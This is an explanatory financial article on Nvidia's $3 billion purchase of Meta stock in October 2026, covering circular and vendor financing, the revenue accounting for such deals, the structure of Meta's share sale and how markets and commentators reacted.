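# Nvidia's $3 billion Meta stake and the debate over chip suppliers financing their customers

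## What circular financing is and when it inflates demand

In late October 2026 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, said it would buy $3 billion of new shares in Meta. AMD, its smaller rival, followed with $1 billion. Both companies sell AI chips to Meta, and the share sale helps Meta pay for them. Critics of Nvidia's investments in other customers had already asked whether suppliers inflate AI spending by giving customers the money to buy their products, and the Meta purchases raised that question again.

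Vendor financing is an old practice in which a supplier helps a customer buy its products by lending to the customer, investing in it or guaranteeing its debts. Carmakers do this when they lend drivers the money to buy a car. In circular financing, a supplier's money goes to a customer and returns to the supplier as sales, directly or through other companies. Most circular deals are also vendor financing, but vendor financing is not always circular. For example, a supplier that guarantees a customer's bank loan helps finance the customer without handing over any cash that could return as sales.

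### Who buys AI chips

Computing equipment accounts for most of the cost of an AI data center. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the American research institute Brookings, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that a 200-megawatt training campus costs about $8.2 billion, with roughly two thirds spent on equipment and the rest on real estate and power. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the American buildout to absorb some $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, which would be more, relative to the economy, than the country's investment booms in canals, railroads and telecommunications.

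The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, the few companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, that operate the largest data centers. Until recently they could pay for their chips out of their earnings. In 2025 the combined capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips) of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet passed $400 billion, over four times the roughly $97 billion they had spent five years earlier. Van Nieuwerburgh reports projections of over $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the cash from the five companies' operations for the first time. While earnings covered all their spending, a supplier's investment was unlikely to affect whether a hyperscaler bought chips. Now the hyperscalers need outside money, although most of it comes from lenders and bond investors.

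Neoclouds are newer cloud companies, such as CoreWeave and Nscale, whose main business is renting out AI chips. They have no large advertising or software business to support them and borrow heavily, often using the chips as collateral. AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic use enormous amounts of computing power but rent much of it from cloud companies. A chip supplier that invests in a laboratory may therefore get its money back only after the laboratory has paid a cloud company and the cloud company has bought chips. The supplier doesn't need to own any part of the cloud company.

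### How a supplier can fund a buyer

The simplest way for a supplier to finance a customer is to buy new shares in it. The customer never has to repay the cash, and the supplier's return depends on what the shares are worth later. If the supplier instead lends the customer money or lets it pay for the goods later, the supplier has a stronger claim, because creditors are repaid before shareholders if the customer fails. But the customer then has to make payments on the debt, as did the telephone companies that borrowed from the equipment maker Lucent in the late 1990s.

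A guarantee is a supplier's promise to pay a customer's lease or debt if the customer does not. Chip suppliers also give a narrower promise, a residual value guarantee, which protects a lender against a fall in the price of used chips. Suppose a neocloud borrows to buy $10 billion of chips, and the supplier promises that they will still be worth $4 billion after three years. If they then sell for $1 billion, the supplier owes $3 billion. Because of this promise, a lender will lend more, or charge less interest, than the neocloud's own credit would justify.

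A warrant is a right to buy a company's shares at a set price once stated conditions are met. A supplier can give a customer warrants on the supplier's own shares and make large chip orders the condition. If the share price rises, the customer's gain works as a discount on the chips. AMD had given Meta warrants before it bought Meta's shares.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, discussed these arrangements in its Financial Stability Report of November 13, 2026. According to the Chinese journalist 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, the Fed observed that makers of graphics processors (GPUs, the main kind of AI chip) often guarantee the residual value of GPUs used as collateral, to support purchases by advanced-computing and language-model companies. Hyperscalers and GPU designers also commonly buy shares in the smaller companies, and the Fed called the dynamic created by this combination of guarantees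 and shareholdings circular financing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, quoted the Fed's explanation of why this escapes notice, which is that companies with strong credit can support weaker projects "without having an immediate, direct effect on the balance sheets" of the stronger companies.

Other definitions are looser. The trade press usually uses the term for a single deal. *Circular Financing Is Quietly Fueling the AI Boom* (Becher, 2025), for instance, describes a loop in which investors give money to a company that then buys their products. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, looked at whole relationships instead. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) counts an investment by one AI company in another as circular if the two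 also traded with each other at any point between 2021 and 2025. This includes suppliers that invest in customers, customers that invest in suppliers, and pairs that sell to each other.

Whether a chip supplier's stake in Meta counts as circular financing depends on the definition. Under the BIS economists' definition, it is circular regardless of its size or terms. Under the trade-press definition, it is circular only if Meta spends the money on chips. The Fed's description fits Meta rather badly, because Meta is one of the strong companies that lend their credit to others.

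Frost and colleagues also measured how common the pattern is. They sorted 1,246 AI companies by their place in the supply chain and matched records of investment deals with records of who sells to whom. By value, 55.2% of the investment in AI companies came from other AI companies. Circular deals made up 16.1% of the deals between AI companies by number but 46.4% by value, so they were much larger on average than the rest. In 64% of the circular deals, the investor was also the supplier.

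These figures overstate how much money circulates because Frost and colleagues could see the total size of a funding round but not how much each investor contributed. If a chip supplier puts $1 billion into a $10 billion round, the whole $10 billion counts as circular. The 46.4% is best read as the share of deal value in rounds where a trading partner invested.

A supplier can have good reasons to finance its customers. Frost and colleagues cite a large literature on trade credit, which holds that suppliers can be efficient lenders because they know more about their customers than a bank does. A chip company sees how heavily its customers use their chips and how quickly they reorder. The trade publication Capacity reported another defence, that advanced chips are hard to secure and the two sides lock in supply by pairing long purchase commitments with financing. Both arguments have force.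 But a bank profits from a loan only if the borrower repays, whereas a supplier also profits from the sale, so it has a motive to fund customers that a careful bank would turn away. The strength of that motive depends on the supplier's margin.

### A $10 billion example

A supplier with a gross margin of 75% spends $2.5 billion making chips that it sells for $10 billion. If it buys $10 billion of new shares in a customer, and the customer spends the whole sum on the supplier's chips, the supplier records revenue of $10 billion and gross profit of $7.5 billion. Ignoring taxes and overheads, its cash falls by the $2.5 billion it spent making the chips, because the $10 billion it invested came back as payment for them. It also holds shares for which it paid $10 billion.

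If those shares become worthless, the supplier writes off $10 billion. After its gross profit of $7.5 billion, it has lost $2.5 billion overall, the cost of the chips, as if it had given them away. Yet the revenue stays in the accounts for the year of the sale, and the write-off may come years later, as a loss on investments.

Now suppose the customer would have bought the same chips anyway, using its own earnings or a bank loan. Without the investment, the supplier would have had the same revenue and gross profit, and $7.5 billion more cash than it started with. The investment therefore added nothing to sales. The supplier exchanged $10 billion of cash for $10 billion of shares, as any other investor might.

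| | Supplier invests, shares hold their value | Supplier invests, shares become worthless | No investment, customer pays with other money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Gross profit | $7.5 billion | $7.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Change in cash | −$2.5 billion | −$2.5 billion | +$7.5 billion |
| Shareholding | $10 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Overall gain or loss | +$7.5 billion | −$2.5 billion | +$7.5 billion |

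If the shares become worthless, the supplier loses less when its investment created the sale than when the customer would have bought the chips anyway. In the first case, it loses the $2.5 billion that the chips cost to make. In the second, it loses the full $10 billion, because it could have made the sale and kept its cash. High margins make generous financing tempting because, on a sale that would not otherwise have happened, the supplier breaks even if the shares keep only a quarter of their value, while a bank that lent the same sum would need all of it back.

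Suppliers are less tempted to finance customers when chips are scarce. If a supplier cannot make enough chips for everyone and another buyer would pay $10 billion in cash, supplying the funded customer means giving up that sale, so the supplier's true outlay is again $10 billion. Financing during a shortage mostly changes who gets the chips, and it adds to the supplier's revenue only once production catches up with orders.

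Accounting rules explain why it is hard to detect circular financing from reported revenue. Under the American revenue standard, ASC 606, a company that pays its own customer must normally subtract the payment from revenue, because the payment works like a discount. The exception is a payment at fair value for something distinct that the customer provides in return, which can include shares. If the supplier in the example had given the customer a $10 billion rebate, it would have reported no revenue and a loss of $2.5 billion. Because it bought shares at fair value instead, it reports the full $10 billion of sales and records the shares as an asset.

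If the supplier overpays for the shares, the excess is deducted from its revenue. If it paid $10 billion for shares worth $6 billion, the $4 billion excess would reduce its revenue from $10 billion to $6 billion. Anyone can check the price paid for shares in a listed company such as Meta against the market price, but the fair value of a private AI laboratory is largely whatever the latest investors agreed to pay, and the supplier may be one of them. Warrants that a supplier gives to a customer are treated more strictly, because they count as a payment to the customer and their value reduces revenue.

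The cash figures can mislead in the same way. The sale raises cash from operations, while the share purchase is recorded in the investing section of the cash flow statement. In the example, free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, is $7.5 billion, although the supplier has $2.5 billion less in the bank. Readers can find the circular part only under purchases of investments.

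### Telling inflated demand from the ordinary kind

A supplier's financing inflates demand to the extent that its customers buy more than they would have with money raised elsewhere. Readers cannot tell this from the accounts, since the supplier in the example reports the same figures whether or not the customer needed its money. The foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) described circular financing as "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". Judging a particular deal requires other evidence, and the size of the supplier's contribution is the natural place to start.

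The funding share is the money a customer receives from the supplier divided by what the customer spends on the supplier's products over the same period. In the example, it is 100%. If the customer had spent $40 billion on the supplier's chips, the share would have been 25%, and at least $30 billion would have had to come from other sources. A very low funding share makes it hard to argue that the supplier is paying for its own sales.

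The funding share can overstate or understate the supplier's role. If the customer spends some of the money on land, power or another company's chips, less of it returns to the supplier than the ratio implies. Borrowing can make the ratio too low. If $10 billion from a supplier persuades lenders to add $20 billion, and the customer buys $30 billion of chips, the funding share is only a third, though the whole purchase may have depended on the supplier's money. With a guarantee, the supplier pays nothing at the outset, so the funding share is zero even where no lender would have lent without it.

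That is why the funding share should be considered together with whether the customer would have bought the chips without the supplier's money. Nobody can observe this directly, but a customer probably did not need the help if it ordered before the financing was on offer or can borrow cheaply on its own credit. Large technology companies have found many willing lenders. According to Lichtenberg, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October 2026, about five times the total for all of 2023. Demand is much more likely to be inflated when the customer is a neocloud that could raise money only after a supplier had bought its shares and guaranteed its chips.

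The contracts would help outsiders judge whether a circular deal inflates demand, but outsiders can't read them. Quartz (2026), reporting on the BIS's annual report, noted that companies often disclose the terms of these deals poorly and that borrowers may pledge the same asset more than once.

A purchase that would not have happened without the supplier's financing is not necessarily a mistake. If the supplier was right about a promising customer that banks had misjudged, the customer will earn enough from AI users to pay for its chips, and the financing will have brought forward a sound investment. If the supplier was wrong, it matters who absorbs the loss.

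If the supplier owns shares in the customer, it bears the loss alongside the other owners. If it has guaranteed the customer's debt, it covers the lenders' shortfall up to the guaranteed amount. If it has promised nothing, the lenders bear the loss themselves. According to the Fed's account in Lichtenberg's article, high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier slices of data-center debt, and some of them may never have dealt with a chip company. A supplier has more reason to choose its customers carefully when it risks its own capital than when it collects the revenue while others hold the debt.

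If AI revenue disappoints, customers order fewer chips, their shares fall, used chips lose value and guarantees come due, all in the same months. A supplier's losses on a stake in Meta would be somewhat limited, because Meta's advertising business would survive a slump in AI. A neocloud has no such business, so a supplier that has bought its shares, guaranteed its chips and counted on its next order would lose on all three together.

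## Meta's share sale and Nvidia's $3 billion purchase

Meta's advertising business is so profitable that the company did not need to sell new shares for more than a decade. Its previous sale was in 2013, according to *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026). On October 26, 2026, Meta announced plans to sell up to $95 billion of stock. This would be the largest equity raise in its history, according to *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow* (Almazora, 2026).

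### Why Meta wanted outside money

Meta expects capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, including principal payments on finance leases, which work much like loans. Its operations generated $97 billion in cash in the first three quarters, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Discloses About $35 Billion in Offerings* (2026). At that pace, they would generate about $129 billion over the year, $6 billion to $16 billion less than Meta plans to spend. Free cash flow in the third quarter was minus $2.12 billion.

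Costs are also growing faster than sales. Meta (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion, up 26% from a year earlier, while costs rose 68% to $51.6 billion. Revenue increased by $13.4 billion and costs by $20.9 billion, so the company's operating margin fell from 40% to 20%.

Some of the spending supports Muse, the AI assistant that Meta introduced on September 8, and the family of models behind it. Muse can use a person's email, calendar, payments and smart-home applications, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Nvidia, Meta deepen AI ties with $3 billion investment deal*. Such an assistant needs a lot of computing power because it may run the model dozens of times to finish one task, whereas a simple chatbot often answers a question in a single run. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants to offer this help to the billions of people who use Meta's services every day.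 Muse's share of the spending is hard to estimate, though, because Meta also uses AI to choose the posts and advertisements people see.

Meta was not short of money in October, having ended the third quarter with about $82 billion in cash and marketable securities, at least five times the year's shortfall. The share sale makes more sense as preparation for later years. *Meta to sell up to $95B in stock* (Deutscher, 2026) describes four planned "superclusters" of more than one gigawatt each. The largest, Hyperion in Louisiana, is to provide five gigawatts. If Hyperion cost as much per megawatt as the training campus in Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate, it would cost about $205 billion, including chips. This extrapolation is crude, but it agrees with the scale in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026).

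Meta told investors that it would also raise money through investment-grade debt and partnerships. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital has committed $7 billion to Hyperion, more than twice what Nvidia is putting into Meta's shares, and Meta plans a similar partnership with the asset manager BlackRock in Texas.

### What Meta sold

The sale has three parts, and Meta carried out only two of them in October.

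| | Amount | What investors buy | When Meta receives the cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A common stock | $25 billion | 40 million voting shares at $625 | By November 19, 2027 |
| Mandatory convertible preferred stock | $12.5 billion | 250 million depositary shares at $50 | When the sale closes |
| Class C common stock | Up to $60 billion | Nonvoting shares at the market price | Gradually, from early 2027 at the earliest |

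Meta first offered $22.5 billion of Class A stock, but had increased the amount to $25 billion when it announced the pricing late on October 26 (Meta, 2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Eyes Record $97.5 Billion Equity Raise to Fund AI Expansion* (2026) gives the new total for all three parts as $97.5 billion, though investors had agreed to buy only $37.5 billion of stock at that point.

Holders of the preferred stock must exchange it for common stock on August 15, 2029. Companies usually pay a fixed dividend on such stock until the exchange, which attracts investors who want income as well as shares. Meta divided each $1,000 preferred share into 20 depositary shares.

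Meta also said in its launch announcement that it expected to give the underwriters, the banks that sell the stock to investors, 30 days to buy up to 37.5 million more depositary shares, which would raise another $1.9 billion. Deutscher reports a further option on "3.375 billion additional shares" of common stock, but must mean $3.375 billion worth of shares, which is 15% of the original Class A offering. At $625 each, 3.375 billion shares would cost more than $2 trillion.

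The Class C stock did not yet exist in October. Meta's board approved it on October 19, and the companies through which Zuckerberg holds his shares consented the next day. Those companies had 56.1% of the votes, so Meta did not need to ask other shareholders. According to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a notice to shareholders, the change takes effect on January 19, 2027. One stated purpose is to raise capital "without diluting the voting power" of the existing shares. As set out in Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026), each holder of a Class A or Class B share will first receive one Class C share as a dividend, and a separate agreement limits when Zuckerberg can sell his.

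Meta plans to sell up to $60 billion of Class C shares through an at-the-market program, in which a company sells new shares gradually at the market price. EconoTimes' *Meta Launches $35 Billion Stock Offerings, Outlines Up to $60 Billion More* (2026) reported that Meta had not agreed terms for the program. Meta could therefore still shrink or abandon it.

Meta would hardly need a new class of stock to protect Zuckerberg's control, which Rijo puts at 60.6% of the vote, in a sale of this size. Its existing shares carry about 5.6 billion votes, and selling $60 billion of Class A stock at $625 a share would add only 96 million. The new class matters more if Meta expects to keep selling shares for years, and the company told shareholders to expect Class C offerings "from time to time in the future".

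Meta has described the purpose of the money in broad terms. MarketWatch's *Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom could buy Meta shares* (2026) gives the stated aim as "AI infrastructure and personal superintelligence", while the launch announcement says the proceeds of the preferred stock are for general corporate purposes. Neither commits Meta to spending a particular sum on chips, whether from Nvidia or another supplier.

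### When the cash reaches Meta

Meta sold the Class A stock through forward sale agreements, under which investors buy shares now but the company delivers new shares and collects the cash later. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026), Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs agreed to supply 40 million Meta shares to the underwriters, and they or their affiliates may borrow those shares from existing holders. Investors pay $625 a share when the sale closes, but Meta receives none of that money then.

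Meta must issue 40 million new shares to the two banks by November 19, 2027, and can do so in stages. The banks pay Meta about $24.9 billion before expenses, or roughly $622.50 a share, which is $2.50 less than investors paid. The banks can then use the new shares to replace the ones they borrowed.

A company that wants money might agree to wait because the arrangement largely fixes the price. The banks would still owe Meta about $622.50 for each new share if its stock fell to $400 before settlement, but Meta would miss out on the gain if the stock rose to $900. Forward agreements usually adjust the price for interest and dividends, so the final sum may differ slightly. Existing shareholders also keep their full percentage of the company until Meta issues the new shares.

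The suppliers had expressed interest in the Class A stock, so the delay presumably applied to Nvidia's $3 billion purchase too. In that case, Nvidia paid for shares that the banks had probably borrowed, and Meta would receive the matching cash only at settlement, perhaps more than a year later. Unless Meta settled early, it would have to use other money to pay for the chips it bought in late 2026.

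The forward sale can still affect Meta's current spending despite the delay, because Meta can run down its own cash more freely when it knows that the banks owe it $24.9 billion. But the delay means that Nvidia's $3 billion does not go to Meta and straight back to Nvidia as a chip payment, as a critic might assume.

### From an expression of interest to a purchase

When Meta launched the sale, it disclosed that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which designs custom AI chips and networking equipment, were interested in buying up to a combined $5 billion of its Class A stock. These were nonbinding indications of interest, which investors use to tell underwriters how much they may buy. According to EconoTimes, Meta gave no figure for any one supplier and warned in its filing that each might buy a different amount or nothing.

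Nvidia (2026) was more definite, announcing in a release dated October 26 that it "will invest $3 billion in Meta's equity offering". Reuters dates the announcement to October 27, probably because it came out late in the day in California, when it was already October 27 in India, where the reporter was based. AMD announced a $1 billion purchase.

Nvidia does not appear to have received a discount. *Meta, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that the suppliers had indicated interest at the public price of $625, which other investors also paid. At that price, Nvidia would have little or no overpayment to deduct from its revenue, so it would report its sales to Meta in full.

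Most of Nvidia's release is about technology. The two companies plan to make the Muse models run faster and more cheaply on Nvidia's equipment. Meta "intends to expand" its use of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's system for training and running AI models, and of Vera CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work alongside the AI chips. The wording is firmer for networking, where Meta "will" deploy Spectrum-X Ethernet equipment and BlueField-4, a processor that manages data traffic. The companies will also consider working together on software for running AI agents safely and monitoring their behavior. Nvidia gave no quantities or delivery dates for any of these plans.

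Nvidia did not say in its announcement that the share purchase was conditional on chip orders. It mentioned the investment after the deployment plans, in a separate sentence beginning "In addition". Meta's intention to expand is also weaker than an order, since Meta could change its mind without breaking a contract. Outsiders can't rule out a private understanding, and the companies announced the investment and the deployment together, which suggests that both saw them as parts of one relationship. But that relationship was older than the share sale. EconoTimes reports that Nvidia and Meta had described a multiyear infrastructure partnership in February, eight months earlier.

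Meta expected the Class A sale to close on October 29, subject to conditions. Nvidia's announcement came three days before that date, so it is evidence of a firm plan but not of a completed purchase. The purchase very probably went through, because share sales this large seldom fall through once the company has set the price.

Broadcom's part is less clear. According to the headline of ServerNews' *NVIDIA, AMD и Broadcom купят акции Meta на $5 млрд* (2026), the three suppliers would together buy $5 billion of shares. The article itself, published on October 28, puts the purchases by Nvidia and AMD at $4 billion and describes Broadcom only as interested. The $5 billion was an upper limit for the group, and Meta never divided it among the three, so Broadcom may have bought less than the remaining $1 billion of stock, or none.

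### How large $3 billion is

At $625 a share, $3 billion buys 4.8 million shares. They carry less than 0.1% of Meta's votes, so Nvidia gained no meaningful say in what Meta buys. The investment would pay for about eight days of Meta's capital expenditure in 2026. The sum is also small for Nvidia, whose latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, according to a November 2026 Xinhua report.

| Compared with | Size | Nvidia's $3 billion as a share |
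|---|---|---|
| Class A stock sold in October | $25 billion | 12% |
| All stock sold in October | $37.5 billion | 8% |
| Whole planned raise, including Class C | $97.5 billion | 3.1% |
| Meta's capital expenditure in 2026 | $135 billion to $145 billion | 2.1% to 2.2% |
| One quarter of Nvidia's revenue | $115.8 billion | 2.6% |

The funding share compares the $3 billion with Meta's spending on Nvidia's products alone, so none of these percentages measures it. Meta's capital expenditure forecast does not give that spending separately. The calculations below therefore try some values for it, using the middle of the forecast, $140 billion, as total capital expenditure.

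If a tenth of Meta's $140 billion in capital expenditure went to Nvidia, Meta would be spending $14 billion on Nvidia's products, and Nvidia's $3 billion would cover 21% of that. The share would fall to 11% if Nvidia received a fifth, and to about 5% if it received two fifths. For the $3 billion to cover half of Nvidia's sales to Meta, those sales would have to be $6 billion, or 4% of Meta's capital expenditure. That is implausible because Nvidia is the market leader and equipment accounts for most of a data center's cost.

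Because of the forward sale, even these figures may be too high for 2026. If Meta settles the agreements in 2027, it will receive no cash from Nvidia's purchase until then, and the proceeds should be compared with Meta's 2027 spending on Nvidia's products.

### Would Meta have bought the chips anyway?

Nvidia's low share of the funding is meaningful because the rest of Meta's fundraising does not appear to have depended on Nvidia's money. Meta can issue investment-grade debt, held $82 billion in cash and securities, and had been working with Nvidia on a multiyear plan since February. It could have paid $3 billion more for chips from its own reserves without noticeably changing its financial position.

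The increase in the Class A sale from $22.5 billion to $25 billion is weaker evidence of investor demand than it seems. If Nvidia and AMD bought $4 billion between them, everyone else bought at most $21 billion, which is less than Meta first set out to sell. Without the two suppliers, Meta might have kept the sale at its original size or accepted a slightly lower price. Their interest, disclosed on the first day, may also have reassured other buyers. These effects could have changed the terms of the sale, but they are unlikely to have determined whether Meta could afford its data centers.

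The investment could have had more influence on which chips Meta buys than on how much it spends. Meta buys from both Nvidia and AMD, and a supplier may hope that owning shares in Meta will help it keep Meta's business. If Nvidia's $3 billion persuaded Meta to order $5 billion of Nvidia's systems instead of a rival's, Nvidia's revenue would rise by $5 billion while total spending on AI stayed the same. That would be a concern about competition between suppliers, but it would not show that their money had inflated demand for AI chips. Three suppliers expressed interest in the same sale, which makes it harder for any one of them to gain an advantage this way.

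Nvidia's direct loss from the purchase cannot exceed $3 billion, because it announced no guarantee of Meta's debts alongside it. If Meta's shares fell by half, Nvidia would lose $1.5 billion, or 1.3% of one quarter's revenue. It has more to lose from a drop in Meta's orders. If Meta were spending $28 billion a year with Nvidia and cut that by a quarter, Nvidia would lose $7 billion in annual revenue, more than twice what it paid for the shares.

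## How markets and commentators received the purchase

Meta's shares had fallen sharply before the public knew that chip suppliers might buy any of them. On October 21 Meta reported its third-quarter results and announced its plan for nonvoting Class C stock. The next day the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 694 points, partly because of Meta's slump, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Sinks 694 Points as Meta Stock Slumps*. Caixin's *英伟达向Meta投资30亿元 AI循环交易延伸至美股七巨头* (2026) puts Meta's loss at nearly 7%. By October 28 Meta's total decline exceeded 11%, Nishant (2026) reported for Reuters in *AI giants’ funding ambitions test Wall Street’s appetite for risk*. The 1.9% fall on October 26, when Meta announced the offering and the suppliers' interest in it, made up less than a fifth of that decline.

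### Share prices from October 26 to 28

Investors had a mixed reaction to the offering on October 26. Meta's stock rose 1.6% before the market opened, according to TechSpot's *Meta plans $95 billion stock offering to fuel AI spending* (2026). Choe (2026) reported in the Associated Press's *Wall Street rises as AI stocks keep swinging* that it then dropped more than 2%, recovered to a gain and closed 1.9% lower. Nvidia gained 2.4% that day and contributed most to the market's rise, after three straight losing weeks.

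Nvidia's announcement seems to have come after the close, so October 27 was the first trading day when investors knew it would invest $3 billion. *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that AMD confirmed its $1 billion investment that day.

| Date | News about the sale | Notable share moves | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Meta announces the offering and the suppliers' interest | Meta −1.9%, Nvidia +2.4% | +0.7% | +0.8% |
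| October 27 | First trading day after Nvidia's announcement; AMD confirms its purchase | Broadcom +4% | +0.6% | +1.2% |
| October 28 | No major news | Oracle +10.7% | +0.3% | +0.3% |

Over the three days, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gained 1.6% and the Nasdaq gained 2.3%. Chip stocks rallied on October 27, but Xinhua's *U.S. stocks extend gains driven by tech rally* (2026) credited a different deal, in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone were financing $63 billion of purchases of Broadcom's chips and networking equipment for the AI laboratory Anthropic. Broadcom had disclosed the financing. Xinhua did not list Nvidia, AMD or Meta among the notable movers on that day or the next.

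Broadcom's stock rose even though the financing it had arranged for a customer's equipment was 21 times as large as Nvidia's purchase of Meta shares. The gain is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors were punishing chip suppliers for helping customers to pay. It does not prove that investors like such arrangements, however, because an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson also upgraded Broadcom that day, citing Anthropic's planned stock market listing.

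### Why prices cannot isolate the purchase

Meta fell 1.9% on a day when the S&P 500 rose 0.7%, about 2.6 percentage points worse than the market. Subtracting the market's return from the company's is the usual way to measure the effect of news, but it is unreliable here because news about AI spending moves the S&P 500 as well as Meta. Nishant cites an analysis by the investment adviser Carson Group in which AI stocks accounted for nearly 75% of the index's return in the first half of 2026.

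A larger problem is that Meta announced its plan to sell up to $95 billion of stock at the same time as it said the suppliers might buy up to $5 billion of it. The planned sale probably pushed the share price down, and the suppliers' possible purchase, if it had any effect, probably pushed it up. The closing price reflects both, so it can't be used to separate one effect from the other.

One reason for the price to fall was dilution, the reduction in existing shareholders' percentage stakes when a company issues new shares. Meta has roughly 2.5 billion shares, and selling $97.5 billion of stock at $625 a share would add about 156 million, shrinking each existing stake by about 6%. This need not make a share worth less, because Meta receives cash for the new ones. But investors often mark a stock down when a company issues more of it, because they suspect that managers think the price is high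 or doubt that the company will spend the money well. Buyers of convertible securities, such as Meta's preferred stock, also often bet against the common stock to limit their risk, which adds to the selling.

Nvidia's 4.8 million shares account for only 0.2 percentage points of that dilution, but Meta's market value fell by about $30 billion that day, ten times what Nvidia planned to invest.

Nvidia's share price would not show whether its own shareholders approved of the purchase, either. Nvidia is worth several trillion dollars, so even losing the entire $3 billion would justify a fall of less than 0.1%, too little to notice among ordinary daily swings. Its 2.4% gain on October 26 added $24 billion for every trillion dollars of its value. If the Meta news contributed to that gain, the more likely reason is that investors expected a better-funded Meta to buy more chips, and they would have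 expected that whoever bought the shares.

Other news also broke during those three days. Anthropic published its listing documents on October 26, and Elon Musk's SpaceX announced a deal worth about $40 billion to lease AI computing power. On October 28 the Federal Reserve left interest rates unchanged, and Oracle's shares jumped after it set an ambitious revenue target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as Fed holds rates steady* (2026). The market's reaction to Nvidia's purchase is hard to isolate even at the opening of trading on October 27, just after Nvidia disclosed the amount, because Meta had also priced and enlarged the offering overnight.

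That price is better evidence of how investors received the sale as a whole. *NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom May Invest in Meta, Their Own Biggest Customer* (Jadeja, 2026) used a Meta share price of $642.62, which appears to be the October 23 close. A 1.9% fall from there gives about $630, so investors bought the new Class A shares at a discount of roughly 1%. That is a small discount for taking $25 billion of stock, although the suppliers may have accounted for up to a fifth of the demand.

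### Suppliers with a reason to keep Meta spending

MarketWatch collected the most direct comments on the suppliers' part on October 26, before Nvidia had named its share.

Ryan Lee of Direxion, a provider of exchange-traded funds, called the suppliers' interest unsurprising because chipmakers need large cloud companies like Meta to keep buying chips and other AI infrastructure. Bob Lang, founder of the options-trading service Explosive Options, agreed, saying chip companies "have a vested interest" in their biggest customers being able to raise money and keep buying.

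Lee and Lang are surely right about the motive, but the deal is too small for their explanation to account for what the money achieved. Even the full $5 billion would pay for only about 13 days of Meta's capital expenditure in 2026, and a company trying to rescue its customer's budget would have to offer much more.

There is also a free-rider problem. If Nvidia's $3 billion kept Meta spending, some of the benefit would go to AMD and Broadcom, which also sell to Meta, so each supplier would rather another one paid. But goodwill with Meta's management belongs to the supplier that earned it. A wish to stay close to an important buyer therefore explains a purchase of this size better than a wish to support the whole chip market.

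### Is capital running short?

Lee also argued more broadly that the amount of capital the AI buildout needs is not widely available. Meta must compete with other AI companies for money as well as chips, because "there's only so many people and companies and entities" that can supply it on this scale.

Meta said in one of its October disclosures that it would be prudent to raise more money before other companies absorbed the available capital, according to a New York Times report cited by Qian (2026) in *外媒：“AI巨头融资焦虑”笼罩华尔街*, a roundup of foreign coverage for the Chinese newspaper Global Times. News of Meta's offering, Anthropic's listing (reportedly worth up to $100 billion), SpaceX's lease deal and Broadcom's financing broke on the same Monday, and the four came to about $300 billion. Alphabet had sold $84.75 billion of equity in June, according to Almazora.

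In the Reuters column *Trading Day*, McGeever (2026) reported that Bank of America analysts expected companies with strong credit ratings to issue $175 billion of bonds in November, a record for the month, mainly because of AI. Investors were still buying the new bonds, but borrowers with lower ratings had begun to come under strain. Lang also questioned how much longer lenders would welcome such large requests.

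Capital had become slightly more expensive for Meta but was not scarce. The company sold $37.5 billion of stock in a day, with a discount of about 1% on its common shares. Nvidia's $3 billion was about 1% of the $300 billion that companies were seeking, so it hardly changes how much is left for others. If Lee is right about the shortage, supplier money matters most to companies that other investors turn away, and Meta is not yet one of them. CoreWeave, a heavily indebted neocloud, is closer to that position because, according to Nishant, its bond yields had soared by late October.

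A chip supplier is also an odd source of relief from an industry-wide shortage of money. Nvidia has so much cash because AI companies and their cloud providers have spent so much on its chips. When it buys shares in one of them, it passes some of that money back. This helps the company that receives it but, unlike a pension fund's purchase, brings no new money into the industry.

### A vote of confidence

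Choe called the suppliers' disclosure a strong signal of interest from companies that stand to gain from more AI investment. Jadeja, writing for the investment site 24/7 Wall St., went further, arguing that suppliers who bought in would be "putting their own capital behind Meta's demand for computing power." The article rated Meta's stock a buy, with a price target of about $804, but did not list supplier investment among the adjustments behind that figure.

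Nvidia's purchase is weaker evidence of confidence in Meta than an ordinary investor's would be, because Nvidia also wants Meta's future orders and might have bought the stake despite doubts. Nvidia knows what Meta has ordered, but it can learn more from those orders about how much Meta plans to spend than about whether the spending will be profitable.

The stake is also cheap for Nvidia. A supplier with private doubts about Meta's AI strategy might well risk $3 billion to please a customer that could spend several times that amount on its products every year. The purchase is reasonable evidence that Nvidia expects Meta to keep buying, but weak evidence that Meta's shares are worth $625.

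### The charge of circularity

Caixin called the purchase circular and said it was Nvidia's first such deal with another member of the "Magnificent Seven", the group of American technology giants that also includes Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Tesla. TechSpot's *Meta gets $3 billion from Nvidia* (2026) was more cautious, saying that investing in a customer that plans to deploy more of Nvidia's hardware adds to the questions about circular financing.

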